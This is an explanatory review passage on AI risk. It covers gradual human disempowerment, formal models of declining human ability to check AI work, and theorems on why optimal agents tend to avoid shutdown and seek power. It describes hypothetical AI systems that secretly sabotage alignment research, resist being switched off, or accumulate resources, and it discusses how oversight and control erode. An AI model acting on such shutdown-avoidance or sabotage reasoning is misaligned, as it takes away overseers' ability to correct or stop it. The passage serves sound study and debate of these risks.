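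Davidson tried to construct a stronger version of the thesis. In his scenario, about twenty companies in several rival blocs build advanced AI systems that don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned. People have to use these systems to keep up with competitors, even though the systems eventually divert more than 99% of resources to ends that nobody values. Users adopt beliefs that excuse this, and honest AI products sell badly. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He doubts that mild misalignment would last, because developers could assign millions of AI researchers to fix it. If those researchers secretly sabotaged the work, they would be misaligned AI that seeks power, and the danger of such AI is a different and more familiar argument.

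Handing over decisions can also be the right choice. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to withhold decisions from an aligned system that would decide better than people. Collins (2026) writes in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* that he has long argued for giving more decisions to algorithms, because decades of research show that statistical prediction can beat human judgement in some domains. But he also fears that competition could extend this until people have no part in the decisions. People who hand over decisions could still control the outcomes they care about, as Chin and colleagues allow, but only while they could change course without losing too much.

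### Slow adoption and organised resistance

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower and safer transition. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy, because people had to invent uses for them and then reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will follow the same pattern, even if the underlying methods improve quickly. As machines take over some tasks, people will move to others, which will increasingly involve specifying what AI systems should do and keeping them under control, much as factory workers came to monitor machines instead of doing everything by hand.

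Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep AI under control mostly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. They agree that having a person approve every action would be hopeless, because either the person would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor. But they see many options between approving every action and trusting AI blindly. Companies can audit systems before deployment, limit what each system may access, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. They can also make actions reversible, which would make it easier to change course.

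These are good reasons to doubt that competition must eliminate all oversight, but they hold only if giving up control hurts the companies that do it. Customers will leave a company whose AI system keeps losing their orders. They are less likely to notice that its staff could no longer run the business without AI, and no single company bears all the harm when a whole industry reaches that point. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to support market pressure, so their position also depends on regulators who can resist the companies' influence.

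Slow adoption is compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' thesis, which does not require sudden change. It would give people more time to respond, which Davidson considers a reason to leave much of the work on these problems until they are easier to see. But waiting is risky if delegation becomes harder to reverse in the meantime. Adoption can also be quick, as when the OpenAI team handed almost all of its code review to agents within five months.

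That example also raises a question about the supervisory jobs Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They predict that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI, in which case human supervisors will still add something. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what people will do if this prediction is wrong. When machines took over muscle work, people turned to brain work, and it isn't clear what they would turn to next. Supervision would provide lasting work only if people remained good enough at it to justify the cost.

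Keeping people involved in the work may not be enough to preserve human control, either. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) expects workers to face competition from teams of people and AI assistants before they face fully autonomous agents. Such teams could win on efficiency even if the assistants had distorted the values expressed in the team's work. Employment figures would not reveal this, because people would still have jobs while the results drifted away from what people would have chosen by themselves.

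In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out the people who would fight it. Jedlička observes that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse and ignore feedback that could slow it down. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have more recently used collective bargaining and strikes to demand protective rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Countries will also take different paths, and Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese government's control over its economy could each change how AI spreads.

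This is a serious gap in the argument, although resistance could also fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it, and that bloc would grow as more incomes came from AI profits. Opponents would therefore have their best chance early, while they could still threaten to strike and people still knew how to do the work. A large region that adopted AI slowly could help everyone else by preserving those skills, but it would need to be rich or secure enough to avoid the military and economic decline that Christiano predicted for states that slowed down.

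## Mathematical models of how human checking declines

The arguments about lost skill and competition don't establish how far human checking would fall or whether it would stop falling. Three models from 2026 address both questions and give different results. In one, an organisation's ability to catch errors drops sharply and then recovers. In another, it declines for as long as automation spreads. In the third, people's skill collapses once AI becomes good enough. Nobody has measured most of the rates these models use, so the models are more useful for showing which assumptions lead to which outcome than for forecasting.

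### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Suppose employees at a company review software changes with the help of an automated checker that occasionally goes down. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, by the economist Li Gan and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, models how well the employees would review the changes without it.

They use signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. A reviewer who rejects every change will catch every error, but that doesn't mean she can recognise one. The sensitivity index *d′* ("d-prime") corrects for this:

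*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that she flags. The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who flags half of the faulty changes and half of the sound ones has a *d′* of 0, because her flags carry no information. One who flags half of the faulty changes and only 5% of the sound ones has a *d′* of 1.645.

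Independent sources of evidence combine like repeated measurements. Averaging four equally good measurements halves the noise, so four equally good sources double *d′*. Because the squared *d′* values of independent sources add, Gan and Gan measure skill in units of squared *d′*. Total skill is a baseline of 0.25, which people have without special training, plus the skill that staff have built up, plus the checker's contribution.

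In one example, a company has had a very good checker working without a break for a long time. Its staff have a trained skill of 0.48, so without the checker their squared sensitivity is 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73, which gives a *d′* of 0.854. The company tolerates 5% false alarms, so *z*(hit rate) is 0.854 − 1.645 = −0.791, a hit rate of 21.5%. Untrained people would have a hit rate of 12.6%. While the checker works, it adds 16 to the squared sensitivity, which raises *d′* to 4.09 and the hit rate to 99.3%.

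Gan and Gan simulated three companies that differ only in the quality of their checker. The figures below are simulated outcomes based on illustrative parameters, not failure rates from real companies.

| Checker | Routine practice kept | Trained skill | Errors caught while the checker works | When it fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
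| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The company with the best checker knows that staff lose 15% of their skill each period and that the checker will sometimes fail, and it bears the full harm of every error it misses. But practice and training cost money, and they improve results very little while the checker works. One more unit of skill on top of 0.48 would raise the hit rate by about ten percentage points with the weakest checker running, but by only about a fifth of a point with the best. The extra skill would help mainly during failures, and a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period. So the company gives up routine practice altogether. It keeps a little training because the first units of training are cheaper than practice.

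This is the right decision by the company's own accounting. Starting from the same level of skill, its expected cost per period, including practice, training and errors, is 0.701 with the best checker and 1.835 with the weakest. Over a long history that includes checker failures, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During those failures, however, it misses 41.3% with the best and 23.0% with the weakest. A company that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the middle checker, its staff would catch 23% of errors during a checker failure if the company bore 30% of the harm, compared with 50% if it bore all of it.

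Once the checker fails, the company increases training because the failure will probably last a while. The gap between the best and weakest checkers shrinks from more than 53 points to 6 within ten periods. This is slow relative to the average failure, which lasts only about eight periods in the simulation. The simulation's assumption that training takes effect in the next period is also optimistic.

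A separate calculation shows that the longer training takes, the more spare skill staff need when the checker fails. Suppose they need a skill of 1 to meet the company's standard, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get nothing from new training until four periods after the failure. If they start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.729 over the next three periods. To still have 1 at that point, they must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.372, or 37% more than the standard requires. If training took eight periods, they would have to start with 1/0.9⁷ = 2.09. A plan to retrain people when the need arises therefore works only if the company already has a reserve of skill or has trainees about to finish.

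The company could also manage with less of that skill by postponing risky changes until the checker was back, or by accepting more false alarms. Raising the tolerated false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would lift the worst-case hit rate from 21.5% to 50.6% with no additional training, but staff would then hold up one in five sound changes. Requiring that staff always be able to catch at least half of all errors unaided would add about 15% to the costs of the company with the best checker and nothing to the costs of the other two.

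The central result depends on human skill and the checker being substitutes. If a better checker made expert judgement more valuable, for example by directing experts to the cases that most needed them, the company might keep more skill. In this detection model, the two are always substitutes if the company tolerates more than about 2.3% false alarms, but under stricter limits they can sometimes reinforce each other. The squares also add up only if people and the checker make independent mistakes. The model leaves out automation bias, so staff who defer to a working checker would do worse than the figures in the table.

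A company might not notice that its reserve was shrinking. If training stopped, the squared sensitivity of the middle company's staff would fall by only about 0.37 in a period, while a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound changes would measure it with a standard error of about 0.8.

### Cheap work and expensive checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of work about as well as people.) The model ranks all tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. Automating task *i* costs *i*/*K*, where *K* is computing power combined with accumulated knowledge. Firms automate a task when that costs less than the wage *w*, so the share of tasks that machines can profitably do is *wK*, up to a maximum of 1.

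The cost of checking a task is *w* × *t*/*S*, where *t* is the time a mistake takes to show and *S* is the checkers' experience. A compiler reveals some coding errors in milliseconds, while a bad investment may look fine for years. Experienced checkers can often predict how something will turn out, which makes long waits less of a problem. Firms check a task if the cost is below their checking budget, *B*. If experience halves, the longest *t* at which a firm can afford to check a task also halves.

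Computing power does not appear in the checking formula. Better monitoring tools could reduce *t*, and liability laws could lead firms to raise *B*, but neither happens automatically as AI improves. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect a growing gap between the share of tasks machines can do and the share people have the resources to check. They expect firms to automate many of the unchecked tasks anyway, because each firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm.

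This gap can be misleading. Suppose machines can profitably do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 60%, but only 20% of tasks fall into both groups. The gap is zero, yet two-thirds of the automated work goes unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from unchecked automated work, but they still use the gap to determine how quickly AI systems drift away from what people want.

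### The lost training ground for juniors

Experience has to come from somewhere. In many professions it comes from routine work, which is also what firms automate first. Catalini and colleagues call the result the "missing junior loop" and describe it with a simple equation:

d*S*/d*t* = *T*ₘ + *T*ₛ − *dS*

People gain experience from the time they spend on routine work (*T*ₘ) and simulated practice (*T*ₛ), and they lose a fraction *d* of it each period. Experience settles where gains equal losses, at *S* = (*T*ₘ + *T*ₛ)/*d*. If people spend half their time on routine work, do no simulated practice and lose a tenth of their experience each period, it settles at 5. If automation then halves the routine work, experience falls towards 2.5, quickly at first and then more slowly, and checking every task eventually takes twice as much effort.

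*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) gives a reason the market might not solve this by itself. In its model, people are novices in the first part of their lives and experts in the second. Novices would pay to learn from good experts, but they can't borrow against their future earnings, so they work in exchange for teaching. A junior lawyer, for example, might draft contracts for modest pay while a partner corrects them. If AI drafts the contracts, the junior has much less to offer in return for being taught.

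Some employment data fit this account. Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated where people mostly used AI to replace work, while employment was stable or growing where AI supported human judgement. This is evidence that some juniors are losing the jobs in which they would have trained. It doesn't yet show that there will be fewer capable seniors, because a shortage would take many years to appear.

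Firms may also change what juniors do instead of hiring fewer of them. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee when the tasks required judgement and knowledge of the context than when the tasks were standardised. The difference was 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Juniors might therefore start on harder work. Their jobs would then still train them only if people can learn to handle difficult cases without first doing many easy ones.

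The equation also assumes, questionably, that people learn nothing from checking, so an expert who reviews AI output all day loses experience at the same rate as someone who does nothing. Bainbridge's observation that people learn best by acting on a process supports a weaker version of this assumption, but a reviewer who finds a subtle flaw has surely learned something. If an hour of checking taught half as much as an hour of routine work, moving people from routine work to checking would halve what they learned rather than eliminate it.

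Whether lost experience makes checking more expensive also depends on wages. The core model holds wages fixed. In an extension, experts' pay rises faster with experience than their speed does, so more experienced experts cost more per check and losing experience no longer makes checking more expensive.

Simulated practice could replace the lost work, and Catalini and colleagues expect AI to make it cheap and realistic. But they argue that if people can simulate a task perfectly, a machine can learn it from the same simulation, so simulated practice can teach people up to the limit of current knowledge but can't prepare them for problems beyond it.

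### Experts who train their replacements

Senior staff face a different problem, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". When an expert corrects an AI system's work, developers can use her correction to train the next system. Her checking protects people from errors, but it also makes her own job cheaper to automate. She gains little by refusing, because someone with similar knowledge will probably agree to be paid for the same work. The OpenAI engineers did something similar when they wrote their coding standards into the repository as fixed rules, although their aim was to keep Codex under control.

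That example shows why the effect on control is ambiguous. A written standard can also become an automatic test that catches errors more reliably than a tired expert. But in the model, a check no longer counts as human oversight once a machine can perform it, so such progress reduces people's role by definition, even if fewer errors get through. Catalini and colleagues also leave the curse out of their core equations, so it doesn't affect their proved results.

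Their equation for alignment does express the idea that AI becomes progressively harder to control. They treat alignment as something people must keep up, like a building that needs repairs. Let *τ* be the degree of alignment, from 0 to 1, *T* the time people spend steering and checking AI, *G* the gap between what machines can do and what people can check (or zero if there is none), and *η* the strength of the drift:

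d*τ*/d*t* = (1 − *τ*)*T* − *τηG*

Alignment settles at *T*/(*T* + *ηG*), where *T* is the share of people's time spent on oversight and *G* is the gap. With *η* = 1, *T* = 0.5 and *G* = 0.4, it settles at 0.56. Doubling the gap to 0.8 lowers this to 0.38. If people stop overseeing AI while a gap remains, alignment decays exponentially towards zero.

This result comes from assuming that the gap causes drift, and nobody has measured how strong that effect is. Having fewer people check an AI system's work doesn't change its goals if developers leave the system unchanged. The system may fail more often on unfamiliar tasks, and its successors may be less aligned if nobody catches its faults, but a model of those processes could look quite different. Developers can still reduce the drift in this equation by aligning a system well at the outset and designing it to act cautiously when oversight falters,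 which lowers *η* and lets alignment settle at a higher level. A fuller version in the same paper adds a separate contribution from safety research and human training data.

Catalini and colleagues prove that, for any given amount of work and practice, people's experience settles at a single level wherever they start. Experience falls as long as automation keeps taking over routine work, and levels off when automation stops advancing. This result is less dramatic than their description of human oversight as unstable and their sketch of a future in which the economy tips into either a "Hollow Economy" or an "Augmented Economy".

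### A threshold at which skill collapses

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) find a tipping point. In their model, better AI can destroy the human skill that exists alongside it. The name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise populations of predators and prey.

The model tracks human capability *H* and the share of tasks that people delegate, *D*, both between 0 and 1:

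d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*²(1 − *D*)

The top line describes skill. People learn at rate *α*, but only from the tasks they still do themselves. Learning is slow for beginners, who have little to build on, and for experts, who have little left to learn. The small number *ε* lets somebody with no skill start learning again. People forget at rate *β*, and faster the more they delegate.

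The last line describes delegation. Here *K* is the AI's capability, not computing power and knowledge as in the economic model. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and they also copy one another, with strength *δ*. The feedback arises because somebody who delegates more gets less practice, falls further behind the AI and so has even more reason to delegate.

When *K* is below 1, there are two stable states. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or lose all their skill and delegate everything, depending on where they start. When *K* reaches 1, the skilled state stops being stable.

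The threshold in the equations is therefore 1. The 0.85 figure comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation added. Average skill at the end of the simulation is above 0.8 when *K* is below 0.80, but drops to 0.594 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. Park and colleagues place the threshold where skill falls most steeply. It ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92 when they vary the other parameters.

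The paper attributes the difference between 0.85 and 1 to random variation, which pushes some people across the boundary between the two states. But the starting point also matters. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks. Solving the two equations from there, with the paper's baseline rates and no random variation, gives full delegation at a *K* of 0.85 and a return to full skill at a *K* of 0.70. People who started with more skill or delegated less could avoid full delegation even with better AI.

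The threshold also depends on "scope", the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform, which the simulation sets at 0.7. Park and colleagues use scope to explain why calculators, which excel at a very narrow task, did not cause a general collapse of skill. The explanation is sensible, but scope doesn't appear in either equation.

### How well the data support the threshold

Park and colleagues calibrated the forgetting rate with one observed decline from each of four fields. In one study, after four sessions, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower on unaided exams than other students. If the rate of forgetting is constant, this loss corresponds to −ln(0.83)/4, or 0.047 per session. The other rates come from colonoscopy, satellite navigation and aviation.

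A single loss measured over a known time can't show whether skill is fading gradually and will level off or is about to collapse, because both curves could pass through the same point. Some of the losses used in the calibration are also rough conversions. The pilot figure treats 38% of pilots failing a task as a 38% loss of average skill. The navigation figure, a loss of about 30%, is converted from a correlation between GPS use and declining spatial memory.

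A larger test fits the model to 102 mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model has three parameters and accounts for about 95% of the variation. Two alternatives fit slightly better but need 16 and 30 parameters, so the model does better on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

But this test uses only the equation for skill. Park and colleagues used data on internet adoption in each country as the amount of delegation, and left out *K* and the equation in which low skill causes more delegation. Without that feedback, the skill equation has a single stable level and no tipping point. A good fit therefore can't support a sharp threshold, even if internet use is a reasonable stand-in for delegation and the pandemic and changes in schooling did not drive the scores. Park and colleagues write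 that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

Their estimate of where current AI falls on the scale is even weaker. They divide AI scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by the scores of human experts, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. By that measure, AI crossed the threshold years ago, and the strongest models are now probably at the cap of 1, where total dependence is the only stable outcome. Exam scores may greatly overstate how much of a job people can hand over to AI. If the scores don't, people who use AI freely should already be losing most of their skill, which researchers could test.

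### What a day of unaided work would achieve

Park and colleagues also simulated a rule that reserves some tasks for people to do without AI. At a *K* of 0.9, average skill ends at 0.159 without the rule and at 0.305 when 20% of tasks, or roughly one working day a week, are reserved. The reserved tasks leave skill 92% higher, but the simulated people started at about 0.8, so they still lose more than 60% of their skill. Park and colleagues had to reserve 40% of tasks for skill to exceed 0.5, their threshold for resilience.

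Unreliable AI has a similar effect. If the AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, skill ends at 0.346 instead of 0.127, because people have to do the work themselves. This supports planned practice over unreliable software, since a company can choose when practice takes place.

People might instead use the time they save to get better at something else. In a two-skill version of the model, this slightly increased total capability, but only while the AI was good at one skill and poor at the other. People lost both skills once the AI was good at them.

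The paper's equations don't support its claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. At the baseline rates, someone who delegates everything falls from a skill of 0.8 to 0.1 in about 70 steps, and someone working without AI climbs from zero to 0.5 in about 90, so relearning takes roughly as long as forgetting. The paper gives a recovery time of about 2,000 steps in one place and about 78 in another. The obstacle to recovery is again dependence rather than slow learning, because someone with little skill has no reason to stop delegating to a capable machine.

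### Decline, collapse or recovery

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) isolates the assumption that creates a tipping point. It models one person who learns from the tasks she does and forgets when she delegates, and compares two versions of her.

In one version of the model, a person always delegates the same share *p* of her tasks. Her skill then settles at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*), where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. With Δ = 2, her skill settles at 0.67 if she delegates 20% of her tasks and at 0.33 if she delegates half. Her initial skill doesn't affect this final level, and delegating slightly more lowers it only slightly.

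In the other version, she compares her own results with the AI's and delegates more whenever the AI does better. She learns and forgets as before, but there are now two possible outcomes. Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5 and hers starts at the same level. If she starts by delegating slightly less than a third of her tasks, she eventually becomes fully skilled and stops delegating. If she starts slightly above a third, she ends up delegating everything and loses her skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that better AI enlarges the range of starting points that lead to the bad outcome. Better AI also hides the problem for longer, because her results look better than they would have without AI until the skill she failed to develop begins to matter. That comparison assumes she could eventually have surpassed the AI by practising, which won't be true of every task.

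Each model's result depends mainly on its assumption about how people respond when their skill falls. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, they don't respond. Advances in automation determine how much routine work is left, so experience declines steadily and then levels off. In the models by Park and colleagues and by Huang and Vishnoi, people delegate more as their skill falls, which lowers it further and produces a tipping point. In Gan and Gan's model, a company has more reason to train its staff as their skill falls, because each extra unit of skill then prevents more errors, so skill dips but can recover.

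Even that company might have little reason to start rebuilding its staff's skill under a stricter standard that tolerated only 1% false alarms. If staff had almost no skill, a little more would help them catch very few additional errors.

Real organisations probably behave partly like each model. An engineer with a deadline is likely to compare her work today with what the AI could produce today, like the person in Huang and Vishnoi's model. To behave like Gan and Gan's company, her employer would have to test its staff without the AI, bear the cost of the errors they missed and afford the training. Competition makes all three harder.

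An employer could also set a minimum amount of unaided work that does not depend on how well the AI performs. If people kept to this minimum and delegated the rest, Huang and Vishnoi's second case would turn back into the first, and the tipping point would disappear. But the minimum would not guarantee much skill. With Δ = 2, someone who did 20% of her work unaided would settle at a skill of only 0.11, and she would have to do two-thirds of it unaided to keep a skill of 0.5.

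## Theorems about power-seeking agents and unverifiable programs

The models of declining skill leave out what AI systems are trying to achieve. In those models, people could become unable to check a machine's work even if it did its job faithfully. The formal arguments are about the machines themselves, and would apply even if overseers had lost no skill. Some theorems show that, under certain conditions, most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Others show that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will do harm. Neither kind of theorem proves that people will lose control of AI, so how fast skills fade could still matter.

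### Power as a means to other ends

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things are useful for so many different final goals that intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. The standard example is a robot that fetches coffee. Even if it doesn't value its own existence, it has a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch the coffee if somebody has switched it off. Bostrom also lists keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. All of these are forms of power or ways of getting it.

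Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, so a very intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily conclude that it should be kind.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built these ideas into an argument with six premises. In paraphrase, by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, that understand what they would gain from power over people, and that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion.
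2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
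6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so their probabilities multiply. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, which he had raised to more than 10% by May 2022. Giving every premise a 60% chance would also produce about 5%.

Instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should serve. This behaviour is misaligned and harmful, but the system isn't trying to acquire more computers or stop its operators from replacing it. Carlsmith hypothesises that in advanced systems that plan, misaligned behaviour will usually come with power-seeking, because power helps with almost any objective. He points to an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. The players earned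 rewards only for hiding or finding, yet they learned to seize and lock the arena's blocks and ramps. The game was simple, and nobody was trying to discourage this behaviour.

### Eighteen orders out of twenty-four

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated the thesis mathematically. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They fixed the environment and worked out which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

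Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to shutdown, which it can never leave. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the agent can enter any one and stay there. Suppose also that shutdown and the three rooms have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and that the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so its brief time in the corridor doesn't count.

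The four rewards can be assigned in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Shutdown is the best choice only if it has the reward of 4, which happens in six of these orders, because the other three rewards can go to the rooms in six ways. In the remaining 18, one of the rooms has the 4, so the agent does best by staying on.

In the general proof, exchanging shutdown's reward with a room's turns any order that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. Each order that favours shutdown therefore has at least one partner that favours staying on, which is how Turner and colleagues proved that staying on is favoured in at least half of all cases. In the example, each of the six orders that favour shutdown has three such partners, one for each room, which accounts for all 18 orders that favour staying on. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli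 used the same kind of reasoning to raise "at least half" to "at least three-quarters" for a small environment. With *n* rooms, the share that favours staying on is *n*/(*n* + 1). They suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying at once.

Turner and colleagues also define power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

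Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and the average is over possible reward functions. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5. The corridor has a power of 0.75, which is the average of the best of three such numbers. An agent that takes the corridor is seeking power in this sense, even if it has only kept its options open.

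### What the theorem assumes

The agent has to care about the distant future. Suppose the reward is 0 in the corridor, 3 for shutdown and 4 in the best room. The agent reaches the best room one step later than shutdown, so waiting is worthwhile only if *γ* is above 0.75. An agent that considered only its next step would compare shutdown with the corridor alone, and over all possible rewards neither would have an advantage.

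The environment must also have a certain symmetry, in which the options that remain after one action include a copy of the options that remain after the other, with the states relabelled. Turner and colleagues argue that this is common where an agent can be shut down, because an agent that is shut down stays in one state, while almost any other action leaves it more than one state to reach.

Each rearrangement of the rewards then counts equally, which is the assumption that matters most for real AI. A developer who wants a machine to accept shutdown would deliberately give shutdown the highest reward. The other 18 orders are irrelevant if she can do that reliably, but a reason to worry if she can't. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good ones.

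Finally, the agent has to behave optimally, which real systems rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed this condition to cover a broad class of decision-makers in which changing a parameter redirects the objective. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They prove, under further simplifying assumptions, that the agent will probably avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation. In the two-door example, an agent that never reached any of the four final states during training could have learned any of the 24 orders.

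Turner later became more cautious. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, which is a reason not to apply results about optimal policies to trained systems. Rewards shape what a system does, but the system may not end up aiming to collect them. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether today's most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

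The model also contains no person who tries to switch the agent off. Shutdown is only an option that the agent doesn't choose. Turner and colleagues inferred that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjectured, without proof, that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and wrote that they did not yet understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) addresses a narrower question that may be more useful to developers, which is how easily an agent that does not resist shutdown could begin to resist it.

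### Useful for most goals, but at what price?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power is useful for most goals, that most agents would pursue it, and that agents would pursue so much of it that humanity permanently loses its own. Each claim could be true without the next. Thorstad gives himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Carlsmith's argument depends on the third claim, and Thorstad finds no good argument for it in the theorems.

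He first objects that the theorem concerns shutdown avoidance, which would explain why people couldn't simply switch off an AI system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the system would try. An agent that stays on in order to save whales also fits the theorem. This is a fair objection to an argument for catastrophe. But for anyone who worries about losing the ability to stop AI systems, a system that resists shutdown is already a loss of control, whatever its goal.

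In his next objection, which is more damaging to the mathematics, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. With nine such states and the original three rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 75% of orders, so most reward functions now favour going there. If the counting argument is sound, developers can solve the problem by building Dreamland. A sophisticated agent seems more likely to see that the nine states are nearly the same and value them alike. In that case, the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do, because it depends on how finely somebody chose to divide up the world.

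Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values tells us much about real agents. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A mathematician can swap these numbers, but that doesn't show that he could easily have ended up with the swapped values. Listing more crimes he could commit doesn't make him more likely to commit one either. AI training, like upbringing, doesn't assign values at random.

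The theorem doesn't address how reliably training instils the values that developers want. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this. He concedes that one agent trained to open chests with keys took to collecting keys and ignoring the chests, but he notes that such systems were very simple. He also asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can identify the right answer when asked, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task when nobody had thought to ask.

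### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis by defining power differently. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, which means it scores every outcome and picks the option with the best average score. An agent's power is the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything it could do in another and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the position with the wider range. Staying on nearly always gives a wider range than shutting down, because an agent that stays on can usually do nothing and get much the same result as if it were off. Dreamland doesn't refute this, because the result holds however many states a modeller divides shutdown into, provided the agent could still choose those states later.

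The wider position is sometimes better in every direction, as it might be when an agent gains money or computing power. Tarsney proves that an agent with any preferences at all will then almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

Most real choices, however, open up some possibilities and close off others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out a single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In a second position, it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving the rest at a sixth each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first position, which guarantees an acceptable result, while the second gives it only a five in six chance of one. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a chance of a half instead of a third.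 Nobody can say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney proves more generally that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

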